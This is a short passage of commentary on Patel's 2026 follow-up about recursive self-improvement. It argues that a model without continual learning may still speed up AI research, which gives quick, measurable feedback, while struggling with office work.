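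Patel hasn't given up his earlier diagnosis. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintained that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack, and that it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. The two positions are compatible because AI research provides many quick, measurable results, so a model with fixed parameters might do well at it while still struggling in an office where the feedback is vague and arrives late. Such a model could also help to invent better methods of continual learning, in which case the missing ability would delay progress less than Patel used to think.
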